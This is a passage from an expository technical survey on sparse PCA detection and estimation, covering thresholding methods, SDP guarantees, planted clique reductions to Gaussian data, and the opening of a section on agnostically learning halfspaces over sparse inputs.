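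Diagonal thresholding also fails if the background is uneven. Suppose the 50 spike features have variance 1.01 each and a combined direction of variance 1.5, while some unrelated features have variance 1.4. The spike is still the direction of largest variance, but diagonal thresholding selects the unrelated features, and more data make this more certain. *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* (Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) gives similar counterexamples for several other fast methods. It also presents a simple method that works on uneven backgrounds. The method starts from each single feature in turn, repeatedly multiplies the current direction by a sample covariance matrix, and keeps only the largest weights each time. It needs on the order of k² log k log d examples if the spike's variance exceeds the rest by a fixed proportion.

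The SDP runs in polynomial time, but it is slow. Iakovidis and Pensia say that existing general solvers take at least d⁴ steps, which is 10¹⁶ for 10,000 features. For very small k, their own algorithm does a similar job in about d² steps, but it still needs on the order of k² log d examples.

### Covariance thresholding

Covariance thresholding reduces the logarithmic factor. It sets the small off-diagonal entries of Σ̂ to zero and then computes the top eigenvector of the result. *Sparse PCA via Covariance Thresholding* (Deshpande and Montanari, 2013) proved that the method works better with a threshold lower than about √(log d/n), the level high enough to remove all the noise.

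A rough calculation shows why. With a threshold of τ/√n, a fraction of about e^(−τ²/2) of the noise entries survive. They are scattered at random and have random signs, so they largely cancel, and their largest eigenvalue is only about √(d·e^(−τ²/2)/n). Thresholding also weakens the spike, by up to kτ/√n. The surviving noise does no more damage than that once e^(−τ²/2) is about k²/d, which means that τ² is about 2 log(d/k²). The spike survives if θ is larger than kτ/√n, so the method needs on the order of

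k² log(d/k²)/θ²

examples, provided that k² is somewhat smaller than d and also smaller than n. The gain over diagonal thresholding is large only when k is close to √d. If k = d^0.25, for example, log(d/k²) is half of log d. For θ below 1, d'Orsi and colleagues later proved nearly the same guarantee for the SDP.

### Sample sizes in a worked example

The table gives the resulting sample sizes for k = 50 and θ = 0.5, with all constant factors dropped.

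| Method | Order of sample size | d = 10,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | k log d/θ² | 1,800 | 2,800 |
| Covariance thresholding | k² log(d/k²)/θ² | 14,000 | 60,000 |
| Diagonal thresholding, SDP | k² log d/θ² | 92,000 | 138,000 |
| Ordinary PCA | d/θ² | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |

With 10,000 features, exhaustive search needs about 1,800 examples but must examine about 10¹³⁵ sets of k = 50 features. Diagonal thresholding needs about 92,000 examples, k times as many, and computes its 10,000 variances with about a billion multiplications. Methods that search over small groups of features fall between these two in both examples and computation. Under the planted clique hypothesis, fast tests cannot avoid the factor k² in the number of examples over a range of parameters.

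The constants in the proofs make the figures much larger. With δ = 5%, Berthet and Rigollet's conditions guarantee that about 500,000 examples suffice for exhaustive search and about 120 million for the SDP, though far fewer would probably be enough. For diagonal thresholding, the estimate above, with its factor of 4, gives about 370,000.

### Where ordinary PCA takes over

Ordinary PCA needs d/θ² examples, because the top eigenvalue of Σ̂ separates from the noise only when θ exceeds √(d/n). Deshpande and Montanari recall that below that level, the top eigenvector is almost at right angles to v. The requirement doesn't depend on k, so ordinary PCA needs fewer examples than diagonal thresholding once k² log d exceeds d. With 10,000 features, this happens at k of about 33. The worked example has k = 50, so ordinary PCA needs fewer examples there, and 40,000 are enough. With a million features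 and the same k, the sparse methods need far fewer examples than ordinary PCA.

Up to logarithmic factors, the crossover is at k = √d, where the gap between fast methods and exhaustive search is widest. Beyond that, exhaustive search needs more examples as k grows, while ordinary PCA still needs d/θ². The gap closes when k log d reaches d, which happens at k of about 1,100 when d is 10,000. *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure* (Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel, 2019) describes the same transition for d of order n, with the SDP as the best known fast method for k up to about √n and ordinary PCA beyond that.

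The gap closes sooner if most of the weights in v have the same sign. One can then add up the features of each example and measure the variance of the total, which is d for pure noise and d + θk for a spike with k equal positive weights. The relative excess is θk/d, so the test needs on the order of d²/(θk)² examples, fewer than ordinary PCA when k is above √d. For d of order n, Brennan and colleagues find that this test removes the gap at k of about n^(2/3). The test detects the spike but does not identify which features are in it.

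### Simulations

Berthet and Rigollet (2012) ran two sets of simulations. The SDP was too slow for these, so they used the upper bound derived above, λ_max(shrunken Σ̂) + kz, minimised over a grid of values of z. They call this statistic the minimum dual perturbation (MDP), and its detection guarantee is of the same order as the SDP's.

One experiment compared MDP with diagonal thresholding on 1,000 data sets with a spike and 1,000 without, for d = 500, n = 200, k = 30 and θ = 4. The distributions of MDP with and without a spike hardly overlapped, but those of the largest diagonal entry were too similar to separate the two cases. Methods with theoretical guarantees of the same order can therefore perform very differently at real sample sizes.

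In the other experiment, Berthet and Rigollet tested whether MDP needs a number of examples proportional to k log(d/k), like exhaustive search, or to k² log(d/k). They fixed θ = 1, took d = 50, 100, 200 and 500 with k equal to √d rounded down, and generated 1,400 data sets for each setting. They set the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 1% or 5% and measured how often the test missed the spike. The miss-rate curves for all four values of d nearly coincided when plotted against k² log(d/k)/n, with a sharp rise at about 0.1, but not when plotted against k log(d/k)/n.

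The second experiment is good evidence that MDP does worse than exhaustive search. It is weaker evidence for the exact form k² log(d/k), because k² was close to d in every run. This means d and k² log(d/k) differed only by the logarithm, which rose from about 2 to about 3 over the whole range. Neither experiment included ordinary PCA, which should also have detected the spike in the first experiment, where d/θ² is only about 31.

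## How does the hardness of planted clique limit fast sparse PCA?

The known fast tests for sparse PCA need about k times as many examples as exhaustive search. Berthet and Rigollet gave a reason to think that no fast test can do much better. They constructed a fast procedure that turns a purely random graph into pure noise, and a graph with a planted clique into data with a sparse direction of high variance. A fast and sufficiently sensitive test for sparse PCA could therefore detect planted cliques. They made this argument in 2012 for two particular tests, the SDP and MDP, and extended it in 2013 to every polynomial-time test, including randomised ones.

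### Turning a graph into a data set

The procedure takes a graph on N vertices and produces n examples with d features, each equal to 1 or −1. Some vertices become examples, others become features, and the edges between them determine the feature values.

1. Draw n vertices at random and call them the right vertices. From the rest, draw N/2 left vertices.
2. Make a table with a row for each left vertex and a column for each right vertex. Write 1 where an edge joins the two vertices and 0 where none does. Discard all other edges.
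3. Add rows of random 0s and 1s until the table has d rows.
4. Shuffle the rows and the columns.
5. Replace every 0 with −1.
6. Toss a coin for each column, and if it lands tails, reverse every sign in that column.

Each column is now one example. Berthet and Rigollet call the procedure the "bottom-left" transformation because, with the vertices in a suitable random order, the table in step 2 is the bottom-left corner of the graph's adjacency matrix, the N × N table that records every edge. When d is smaller than N/2, one can draw just d left vertices and skip step 3. The procedure takes little longer than writing down the data set.

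Here is the procedure on a graph with 12 vertices, in which vertices 1 to 6 form a clique. Suppose the right vertices are 2, 5, 9 and 11, and the left vertices are 1, 3, 4, 7, 8 and 12. Let d = 8, so step 3 adds two random rows, A and B. Suppose the coin tosses reverse the columns of vertices 5 and 9. The table omits the shuffle to keep the clique rows together.

| Row | 2 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 2, final | 5, final | 9, final | 11, final |
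|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clique) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (clique) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 (clique) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| A (random) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| B (random) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

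Vertices 2 and 5 belong to the clique, so their columns contain only 1s in the three clique rows. In the final data, the entries in those rows are all 1 for vertex 2, all −1 for vertex 5, and mixed in sign for vertices 9 and 11.

Let v be the direction with weight 1/√3 on each clique row. The squared scores of the four examples along v are 3, 3, 1/3 and 1/3. Their average is 1.67, compared with an expected value of 1 for pure noise. In a table this small, unrelated rows can reach the same average by chance, as rows 3, 7 and A do. The clique rows stand out only in much larger graphs.

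### A random graph becomes pure noise

In a purely random graph, every entry of the table in step 2 is an independent coin toss. This requires that the left and right vertices not overlap, because otherwise the table could record the same edge twice. Step 3 adds more independent coin tosses. Step 6 doesn't change the distribution in this case, because reversing the signs in a column of independent random signs gives another column of independent random signs.

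Converting a random graph gives exactly n independent examples, each made of d independent random signs. Every feature has variance 1 and no two features are correlated, so the variance along any unit vector v is the sum of its squared weights, which is 1. The examples therefore count as pure noise in the detection problem, although their values are ±1 instead of Gaussian. A test has exactly the same probability of a false alarm on converted random graphs as on random signs drawn directly.

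### A planted clique becomes a sparse direction

Now suppose the graph contains a clique of size κ. Each right vertex belongs to it with probability κ/N, and about κ/2 clique vertices end up on the left. Let v have weight 1/√k on k of the rows of these left vertices.

If an example comes from a clique vertex, its k entries in these rows are all equal, so its score along v is √k or −√k and its squared score is k. If it comes from any other vertex, the k entries are independent random signs, and the expected squared score is 1. The variance along v is therefore

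(κ/N) · k + (1 − κ/N) · 1 = 1 + (k − 1)κ/N,

which means that the signal strength is

θ = (k − 1)κ/N.

Step 6 needs the sign reversals because sparse PCA assumes features with mean zero, and without them each clique feature would have a mean of κ/N. Reversing the signs of a whole column removes this mean but doesn't change whether two features in that column agree, so the clique features stay correlated.

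For example, a graph might have N = 100 million vertices and a clique of κ = 8,000, slightly below √N = 10,000. Converting it to sparse PCA could give n = 10 million examples with d = 50 million features and sparsity k = 2,000. About 800 of the examples come from the clique, and in each of them a particular set of 2,000 features all have the same sign. The other examples are pure noise. The signal strength is 1,999 × 8,000 / 100,000,000, or about 0.16. Ignoring constant factors, exhaustive search can detect a signal of √(k log d/n), or about 0.06, while the SDP needs k√(log d/n), or about 2.7. The signal is between these two thresholds, so exhaustive search should succeed where the known fast tests fail.

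The position in the gap depends on the size of the clique. If N is a fixed multiple of n and κ is just under √N, the signal is

θ ≈ kκ/N ≈ k/√N,

which is a constant times k/√n. Only a constant and a factor of √(log d) separate this from the level that the SDP reaches. Larger cliques would produce stronger signals, but the eigenvalue test can already find cliques larger than √N, so a reduction from them would prove nothing about sparse PCA.

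### Why the graph must be much larger than the data set

Guarantees for sparse PCA tests assume independent examples, but the examples made from a planted graph are not quite independent. The right vertices are drawn without replacement, so each clique vertex drawn leaves one fewer for the remaining draws. The number of examples that come from the clique therefore varies slightly less than it would if each example came from the clique independently with probability κ/N. In the example above, this number averages 800 in both cases, but its standard deviation is about 26.8 for the converted graph and 28.3 for independent examples.

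The total variation distance between the two versions limits how much this can affect a test, because it is the largest difference between the probabilities that their distributions give to the same event, and "the test reports no spike" is one such event. If the distance is at most δ/5, a test that misses spikes with probability at most δ on independent examples misses them with probability at most 1.2δ on converted graphs. Berthet and Rigollet chose 1.2δ in their planted clique hypothesis to leave room for this error from the reduction.

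The two versions differ only in which examples come from the clique, because the other entries are independent coin tosses in both. By symmetry, the order of the examples carries no information, so the distance between the versions depends only on the number of clique examples. When n is a tenth of N, as in the example above, a normal approximation gives a distance of about 2.5%. With 25 vertices per example, it would be about 1%.

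Berthet and Rigollet use a general inequality that Diaconis and Freedman published in 1980, which bounds the distance by 4n/N. They also have to allow for the chance that fewer than k clique vertices land on the left, and this brings their total to 16n/N. Their main lemma has two principal conditions:

- N is at least 80n/δ, which keeps the total below δ/5. For δ = 5%, this means 1,600 vertices per example.
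- nκ/N is at least 4k, which ensures that the left side contains enough clique vertices.

Under these conditions and a milder one, the converted planted graph is within total variation distance δ/5 of independent examples with variance 1 + (k − 1)κ/N along some k-sparse direction. The rows that carry the spike are random, which doesn't matter because a test that works for every sparse direction also works for a random one.

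It matters that N can be proportional to n. A cruder argument, which compared the lists of vertices, would need N to be larger than about n², because n independent draws from fewer vertices usually contain a repeat. With N = n², the signal k/√N would be k/n, which is weaker than √(k/n). Even exhaustive search could not detect it, so the reduction would show no gap.

The constants in the lemma are large. With N = 1,600n and κ at most √N, the signal is at most k/(40√n), which exceeds √(k log d/n) only if k is more than 1,600 log d. The condition on nκ/N also requires k to be at most √n/160. Together, these conditions require k above about 50,000 and n above about 60 trillion. More careful estimates would reduce these numbers, as the figure of 25 vertices per example suggests. Even so, the theorem describes how the requirements grow with problem size but does not give a usable lower bound for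 a particular data set.

### The theorem and its range

To state the result, Berthet and Rigollet use a scale of signal strengths √(k^α/n), where α lies between 1 and 2. Apart from logarithmic factors, α = 1 corresponds to the information-theoretic limit and α = 2 to the level that the SDP reaches. They fix a value of α below 2 and a positive number μ below 1/(4 − α), and they consider all combinations of d, n and k that satisfy four conditions:

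- k ≥ n^μ
- k ≤ d^0.49
- n < d
- 15√(k log(6ed/δ)/n) ≤ 1

Exhaustive search can detect some signal below 1 under the last condition.

For every such combination, the theorem supplies a graph size N and a clique size κ for which the reduction works. Converted random graphs are pure noise. Converted planted graphs are within total variation distance δ/5 of independent examples with a k-sparse direction of variance 1 + θ, where θ is a constant times √(k^α/n). Running any test for sparse PCA on the converted graph therefore gives a test for planted clique whose error is larger by at most δ/5. Up to a constant factor, the clique size lies between N^μ and N^(b/2), where

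b = 1 − (2 − α)μ.

The simplest choice of N, a fixed multiple of n, shows where this exponent comes from. With κ = N^(b/2), the signal kκ/N is, up to a constant,

k · n^(b/2 − 1) = (k/√n) · n^(−(2−α)μ/2).

The target can be written in a similar form:

√(k^α/n) = (k/√n) · k^(−(2−α)/2).

Since k is at least n^μ, the factor k^(−(2−α)/2) is at most n^(−(2−α)μ/2), so the converted graph has at least the target signal, up to a constant. For example, with α = 1.9 and μ = 0.4, b is 0.96, and the theorem relies on the hardness of planted cliques with up to N^0.48 vertices. The lower end of the clique range is smaller than the upper end because μ is required to be below 1/(4 − α).

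α has to stay below 2 because at α = 2 the formula would give b = 1 and cliques of √N vertices, while the planted clique hypothesis covers only sizes N^c with c below 1/2. A fast test could therefore still improve on k/√n by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of k.

The theorem requires k to grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n. If k stays fixed, exhaustive search takes polynomial time, as in the parity example, so there is no gap to prove. If k grows, but more slowly than every power of n, exhaustive search takes more than polynomial time, yet the reduction does not cover this case. As μ approaches zero, b approaches 1, and the argument would again need cliques closer to √N than the hypothesis allows.

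The sparsity k also has an upper limit of about √n, because the construction needs a clique with more than k but fewer than √N vertices. Berthet and Rigollet do not list this as a separate condition, but their guarantee for the SDP also needs it, because it assumes that k² log d is smaller than n. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* states Berthet and Rigollet's result with the restriction that k is at most √n, up to logarithmic factors. The condition n < d is less important, and Berthet and Rigollet describe it as an artefact of the reduction that one could perhaps remove.

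### What a better test would imply

Suppose a polynomial-time test could detect signals of strength √(k^1.9/n), with false-alarm and miss probabilities below δ for all large problems in the range. To decide whether a graph has a planted clique, one could convert the graph into a data set, run the test and report a clique whenever the test reports a spike. This procedure would raise a false alarm on a purely random graph with probability below δ and miss a planted clique with probability below 1.2δ. The conversion also takes polynomial time, so the whole procedure would be a polynomial-time test for cliques of size N^c with c below 1/2, which the planted clique hypothesis rules out.

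The same argument works for every α below 2 and gives the corollary in the 2013 paper. If the planted clique hypothesis holds, the smallest signal θ that polynomial-time tests can detect satisfies, up to constants,

√(k^α/n) ≤ θ ≤ √(k² log d/n) for every α < 2.

The upper bound comes from the SDP and does not depend on any assumption. The lower bound, like the planted clique hypothesis, applies to a fixed test only when the problem is large enough.

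A fast test therefore needs a signal about √k times stronger than exhaustive search does. The detectable signal shrinks only as 1/√n, so making up for this factor takes k times as many examples. For a given θ, the corollary implies that k^α/θ² examples are too few for any fast test, up to constants and for every α below 2.

The corollary applies to tests that must succeed on a broad class of distributions, including the ±1 data from the reduction, so it does not directly rule out a fast test that works only on Gaussian data.

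The reduction also does not rule out a test that runs in about n^(log n) steps, slightly more than polynomial time, and needs only slightly more examples than exhaustive search for a sparse direction. An exhaustive search for a planted clique examines roughly N^(2 log₂ N) sets of vertices, so no reduction from planted clique can show that sparse PCA takes longer than that. Exhaustive search for a sparse direction examines about (d/k)^k sets of features, which is far more when k is a power of n.

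The result also depends heavily on the exponent in the planted clique hypothesis. Suppose a new algorithm could find all planted cliques larger than N^c, for some c below 1/2, and only smaller ones remained hard. The strongest signal for which the reduction shows hardness would then be about k · n^(c−1). This exceeds the information-theoretic limit only if k is larger than n^(1−2c), and k must also be smaller than the clique, which has at most about n^c vertices. With c = 0.4, the reduction would still show a gap for k between n^0.2 and n^0.4. At k = n^0.4, it would rule out fast tests for signals up to about n^(−0.2), while exhaustive search can detect n^(−0.3) and the SDP needs n^(−0.1). If c were 1/3 or less, no k would meet both conditions and the reduction would show no gap, as *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* points out.

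No such algorithm is known. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (Choi, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) still describes planted clique as "a canonical source" of statistical-computational gaps. Researchers have since built reductions from planted clique to other statistical problems. Kunisky and Mao list detecting unusual blocks in noisy matrices, detecting hidden communities in graphs, and several clustering problems.

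## Does the limit hold for ordinary Gaussian data and for estimation?

The ±1 data from the 2013 reduction are very different from the Gaussian data of the spiked covariance model, because a few examples carry all of the signal. In the earlier case with θ = 0.16, the 800 or so clique examples have a score of 45 or −45 along the hidden direction. In Gaussian data of the same strength, every example carries a little of the signal, and each score has variance 1.16 instead of 1. The clique also leaves about 4,000 features correlated, which is too many because the hidden direction uses only 2,000.

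The 2013 theorem therefore does not rule out a fast test that works only on Gaussian data. Berthet and Rigollet require a test to succeed on a broad class of distributions because, they argue, "interesting testing procedures should be robust".

The defence is partly convincing, because exhaustive search and the SDP both succeed on the whole class. But fast algorithms sometimes depend on the exact form of the data, as Gaussian elimination does when it learns parities from noiseless labels. Brennan and colleagues add that researchers studying robust algorithms usually start from a specific model, such as the spiked covariance model, and let an adversary corrupt some of the data. Even after this corruption, the data remain far from many of the distributions in the broader class.

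### Why single examples cannot be converted

*Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019) gives a short argument that we cannot fix this by converting each column of ±1 entries into a Gaussian example with a random procedure that doesn't use the clique's location. A column from a planted graph differs from a column of coin tosses only if its vertex belongs to the clique, which happens with probability κ/N. The total variation distance between the two kinds of column is therefore at most κ/N, and no such procedure can increase it. But a Gaussian example with a spike is at a distance of order θ from pure noise. Converting columns separately can therefore produce only signals of order κ/N, which are too weak for even exhaustive search to detect.

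In the example above, κ/N is 0.008%, while a Gaussian example with θ = 0.16 is at a distance of about 3.6% from pure noise. A successful conversion has to mix different columns.

### Turning coin tosses into Gaussian numbers

Brennan and colleagues, who first presented their work in 2018, begin their conversion by replacing each entry of the graph's table with a Gaussian number. An entry that joins two clique vertices should become a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, and every other entry a standard normal draw. The table doesn't show which entries belong to the clique, so the procedure can use only the fact that clique entries are always 1, while the others are 0 or 1 with equal probability.

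They call their solution a rejection kernel. For planted clique it has two rules:

- If the entry is 1, draw a number from the normal distribution with mean μ.
- If the entry is 0, draw z from the standard normal distribution and keep it with probability 1 − ½e^(μz − μ²/2). Otherwise, draw again.

The exponential is the ratio φ_μ(z)/φ₀(z), where φ_μ and φ₀ are the normal densities with means μ and 0. The numbers kept under the second rule therefore have density 2φ₀ − φ_μ. A coin toss leads to each rule half the time, so its replacement has density

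½φ_μ + ½(2φ₀ − φ_μ) = φ₀,

which is the standard normal density. A clique entry always falls under the first rule and gets mean μ. With μ = 0.1, the second rule keeps the value 1 with probability 45% and the value −1 with probability 55%. Its numbers average −0.1, which cancels the average of 0.1 from the first rule.

The keeping probability would be negative for z above (log 2)/μ + μ/2, so the procedure always rejects such values, which introduces a small error. With μ = 0.1 the cutoff is about 7, which a standard normal number exceeds about 1.5 times in a trillion draws. Larger tables have more entries, so they need a smaller μ, of order 1/√(log N). This is why the final results lose a logarithmic factor.

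Another difficulty is that the table records each edge twice, once on each side of the diagonal. The procedure therefore makes two copies of the graph with the same clique but independent noise. If an edge is present, both copies receive it. If it is absent, the procedure adds it to only the first copy with probability 0.414, to only the second with probability 0.414, and to neither with probability 0.172. Outside the clique, each copy then contains each edge independently with probability 0.707. The two copies are independent of each other because both contain a given edge with probability 1/2, which is 0.707². One copy fills the table above the diagonal and the other fills it below. The rejection kernel also works with an edge probability of 0.707.

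### Rotating the signal across the examples

Each entry of the table is now standard normal noise, with μ added where one of the κ clique rows meets one of the κ clique columns. Suppose the table has n rows for the features and n columns for the examples. The signal is still in only κ of the n examples.

To spread the signal out, the procedure applies one random rotation of n-dimensional space to every row. The rotation does not change the distribution of the noise, because a vector of independent standard normal numbers is equally likely to point in any direction. The signal in each clique row is the same vector, with μ in κ positions and 0 elsewhere, so its length is μ√κ. The rotation turns it into a vector of the same length in a random direction, whose n coordinates are nearly independent normal numbers with variance μ²κ/n.

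After the rotation, each example consists of noise plus one random shift that all κ clique features share. An example from the spiked covariance model has the same form, namely noise plus √θ·g·v, where g is a standard normal number and v has weight 1/√κ on each clique feature. Matching the variances gives θ/κ = μ²κ/n, so

θ = μ²κ²/n.

The coordinates of the rotated vector are only nearly independent, since their squares must add up to a fixed total. Brennan and colleagues therefore keep only a small fraction of the columns. By a theorem of Diaconis and Freedman, 100 coordinates of a random direction in 10,000 dimensions are within a distance of about 2% of independent normal numbers. The 2019 paper avoids discarding most of the columns by varying the mean at random from column to column, which gives the signal's squared length the distribution it would have if the coordinates were truly independent.

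With k = κ, this conversion shows that fast tests cannot detect Gaussian spikes weaker than about k²/n, for k up to √n. Gao, Ma and Zhou had already reached this level in a 2017 paper by converting the clique's entries into mixtures of two Gaussian distributions. Their result covers only tests that must work without being given the exact parameters, while Brennan and colleagues also rule out fast tests that are given k and θ.

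The known fast tests need a signal of k/√n, which is larger than k²/n whenever k is below √n. In terms of sample size, the rotation argument rules out fast tests with fewer than about k²/θ examples, while the SDP needs k²/θ². For θ = 0.1, a fast Gaussian test might still have existed in the tenfold range between these sizes. If k is below n^(1/3), the argument shows no gap between fast tests and exhaustive search, because k²/n is then smaller than the signal that exhaustive search needs.

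### Closing the remaining range

The levels k²/n and k/√n coincide at k = √n, where both equal 1. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* starts from there and thins out the spike. After rotating a table with a clique of size κ just below √n, the procedure keeps each feature with probability k/κ and replaces the others with fresh noise. About k spike features survive, and the signal falls in proportion, to

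θ = μ²κk/n.

Since κ is close to √n, this is k/√n up to a logarithmic factor, which matches the known fast tests for every k below √n, provided d is at least n. The formula is essentially the 2013 one, where θ was about kκ/N. Berthet and Rigollet did not need to remove the surplus clique features, because their class of distributions allows such features.

Thinning makes the number of spike features, k, random. If 1,000 features each survive with probability 10%, about 100 remain, with a standard deviation of 9.5, and θ varies in the same proportion. The result therefore applies to tests that still work when k and θ are slightly uncertain, but it might not apply to a test designed for their exact values.

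For k above √n, Brennan and colleagues enlarge the spike instead. They split the features into two halves, A and B, and replace them with (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. The noise keeps its distribution, θ stays the same, and the number of spike features roughly doubles. Repeating this step from k = √n and θ = 1 shows that ordinary PCA is the best fast method for larger k when d is of order n. The subtraction gives the spike both positive and negative weights, so the simple test that adds up all the features doesn't help.

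### Relying on smaller cliques

Like the 2013 reduction, the thinning argument weakens if planted clique is hard only for cliques much smaller than √N, and it shows no gap if the problem is hard only for cliques up to size N^(1/3). The 2019 paper therefore gives another reduction, which builds the sample covariance matrix first and then the examples.

A rough calculation shows the advantage of converting the clique to a sample covariance matrix instead of to Gaussian examples. The clique contributes κ² entries with signal of constant size, so its squared signal totals about κ². In n Gaussian examples, the squares of the signal √θ·g·v add up to about nθ, so a conversion that preserves the total gives θ = κ²/n. In the sample covariance matrix, scaled so that the noise entries have variance 1, the signal is √n·θvvᵀ and its squares add up to nθ². Preserving the total then gives a larger value,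 θ = κ/√n, which is the level that fast tests reach for any clique size.

The entries of a sample covariance matrix depend on one another, which makes the matrix hard to imitate. But when n is much larger than N³, it is almost indistinguishable from a matrix of jointly Gaussian entries, which is a sum of simple independent pieces. The reduction generates each piece from a separate copy of the graph, using rejection kernels and rotations. It then produces n examples by multiplying the square root of the matrix by a random set of perpendicular unit vectors, and adds features of pure noise to bring the total number of features to d.

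If cliques of size up to N^c are hard to detect for some c of at most 1/2, the reduction shows that fast tests need a signal of about k/√n for all k up to about the smaller of n^(c/3) and d^c. This result is for exact values of k and θ. A fast test that did substantially better throughout that range would detect cliques of size N^c for every c above zero. The range is narrow, since with a billion examples n^(c/3) is about 32 if c is 1/2 and 10 if c is 1/3. For exact k and θ, the paper leaves the tight bound open at larger k below √n.

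This reduction also works for planted dense subgraphs, in which the κ chosen vertices are more densely connected than the rest, but not fully. It can therefore be used to rule out tests that run in about n^(log n) steps, which a reduction from planted clique cannot do. No algorithm of that speed is known for the subgraph problem when the difference in density shrinks like N^(−ε′) for a small constant ε′. If none exists, tests of that speed also fail on sparse PCA for signals up to about k/n^(1/2 + ε′/3).

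### When the sample is larger than the number of features

The thinning argument requires d to be at least n. Bresler and Harbuzova (2025), in *Computational Equivalence of Spiked Covariance and Spiked Wigner Models via Gram-Schmidt Perturbation*, study larger samples by comparing sparse PCA with the spiked Wigner model, whose data are a single symmetric d × d matrix λvvᵀ plus independent Gaussian noise. Subtracting the identity from a sample covariance matrix and multiplying by √n gives a matrix with the same average as the spiked Wigner matrix with λ = θ√n, but its noise entries are dependent. The two kinds of noise become indistinguishable when n is much larger than d³, but are almost perfectly distinguishable when n is much smaller than d³.

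Earlier reductions turned spiked Wigner matrices into sparse PCA data. Bresler and Harbuzova constructed the first reductions in the other direction. For n above d, they make two noisier copies of the data set, one by adding fresh noise and the other by subtracting the same noise. In one copy they replace the d feature columns with perpendicular unit vectors, using the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which removes from each column its overlap with the previous ones. They then multiply the other copy by these vectors. If the data are pure noise, the entries of the product are exactly independent. Most of the proof shows that a spike survives this procedure, since a spike in the early columns also affects the later ones. Further steps remove the remaining distortions.

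Combined with the earlier reductions, the result makes the two models computationally equivalent throughout the hard range when n is much larger than d³. They are also equivalent at the boundary between easy and hard when n is of order d. For these sample sizes, the boundary therefore holds in one model if and only if it holds in the other, even if planted clique turns out to be easy.

When n is between d and d³, the known reductions from the Wigner model to sparse PCA establish hardness only for k up to about n^(1/6). With 1,000 features and 100,000 examples, that limit is about 7. For larger k, the best known fast methods fall short of exhaustive search, but these reductions do not show that the gap is unavoidable. Bresler and Harbuzova point out that a better reduction from the Wigner model would immediately extend the equivalence.

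### Estimating the direction

In most applications, the user wants to know the direction v and not only whether it exists. Wang, Berthet and Samworth (2014), in *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components*, measure the error of an estimate by the sine of its angle to v, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is a right angle. They consider a broad class of distributions, as in 2013, but require the sample variances to concentrate along all sparse directions at once. Over this class, the smallest achievable worst-case error is of order

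√(k log d/(nθ²)),

and exhaustive search attains it. A version of the SDP has an error of at most 24.7 times √(k² log d/(nθ²)). For the same error, the SDP's guarantee again requires about k times as many examples.

They then prove a lower bound for fast estimators, using a weaker planted clique hypothesis than the one from 2013. For every α below 1, there is a range of sample sizes in which the worst-case error of any fast estimator exceeds √(k^(1+α) log d/(nθ²)) by a factor that grows without limit. In general, no fast estimator converges to v in this range. The proof adapts the 2013 conversion of graphs into data, so the bound also doesn't cover estimators that work only on Gaussian data.

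The Gaussian results for detection fill this gap, because a fast, accurate estimator would also give a fast test. The test runs the estimator on half of the examples and measures the variance of the other half along the estimated direction. In pure noise, this variance is close to 1, since the direction does not depend on the second half. If there is a spike and the estimate is reasonably accurate, the variance is higher by a fixed share of θ, which is easy to detect at any signal strength that exhaustive search can handle. The 2019 paper describes a similar argument, in which the reduction itself produces two data sets with the same hidden direction.

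The converse fails because the test that adds up the features can detect a spike without locating it. Brennan and colleagues showed that, for k above √n, no fast method can locate the spike features when the signal is weaker than ordinary PCA needs, provided a conjecture about finding dense subgraphs holds.

Estimation also differs from detection when examples are plentiful. Wang and colleagues proved that, under additional assumptions, a modified SDP attains the same order of error as exhaustive search once the sample is large enough. This is because a fast method can then identify the relevant features, and ordinary PCA on those features alone is accurate. In the earlier example with k = 50, θ = 0.5 and d = 10,000, a million examples are enough for diagonal thresholding to pick out the spike features, because the sample variances of noise features rarely exceed 1.006. Running PCA on the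 selected features gives an error of about 0.02, whereas the general rate for the SDP, with its constant dropped, is 0.3.

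## How much data is enough to learn a halfspace over sparse vectors?

In sparse PCA, every example has d non-trivial features, and the hidden direction uses only k of them. Daniely and colleagues studied a prediction problem in which the examples themselves are sparse. Each input x is a list of d entries equal to 1, −1 or 0, with at most k of them non-zero. A halfspace gives every feature a weight and predicts the label

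h(x) = sign(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b),

which is 1 or −1. The offset b is the same for all inputs, and all d weights may be non-zero.

Such inputs arise when there are many possible features but each example has only a few. To predict whether someone who types a search query will click on an advertisement, one can use every English word as a feature and set the entries for the words in the query to 1. One can also represent a match between players i and j as a vector with 1 in position i, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. If the weights measure the players' strength, the halfspace with b = 0 predicts that i wins whenever wᵢ is larger than wⱼ.

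Other authors use the name "sparse halfspaces" for halfspaces with only k non-zero weights, whose inputs need not be sparse. *The Polynomial Method is Universal for Distribution-Free Correlational SQ Learning* (2020) discusses that problem. A number of examples polynomial in k log d is enough in principle, but no known efficient learner succeeds with that few on every distribution.

### Learning without a perfect rule

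The learner receives n labelled examples, drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and returns a predictor. The predictor's error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same distribution. In agnostic learning, the distribution is arbitrary, and the predictor's error must be within ε of the lowest error that any halfspace achieves. Daniely and colleagues require the learner to succeed with probability at least 9/10.

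Suppose Ann always beats Bob, Bob always beats Carol, and Carol always beats Ann. If the three matches are equally common and the players in each are listed in random order, the best halfspace is wrong a third of the time, because no ranking fits all three results. With ε = 0.1, an agnostic learner may be wrong up to about 43% of the time.

A proper learner must return a halfspace, while an improper learner may return any predictor that runs in polynomial time. An improper learner's predictor can have lower error than every halfspace. For example, a list of the three results predicts these matches without error.

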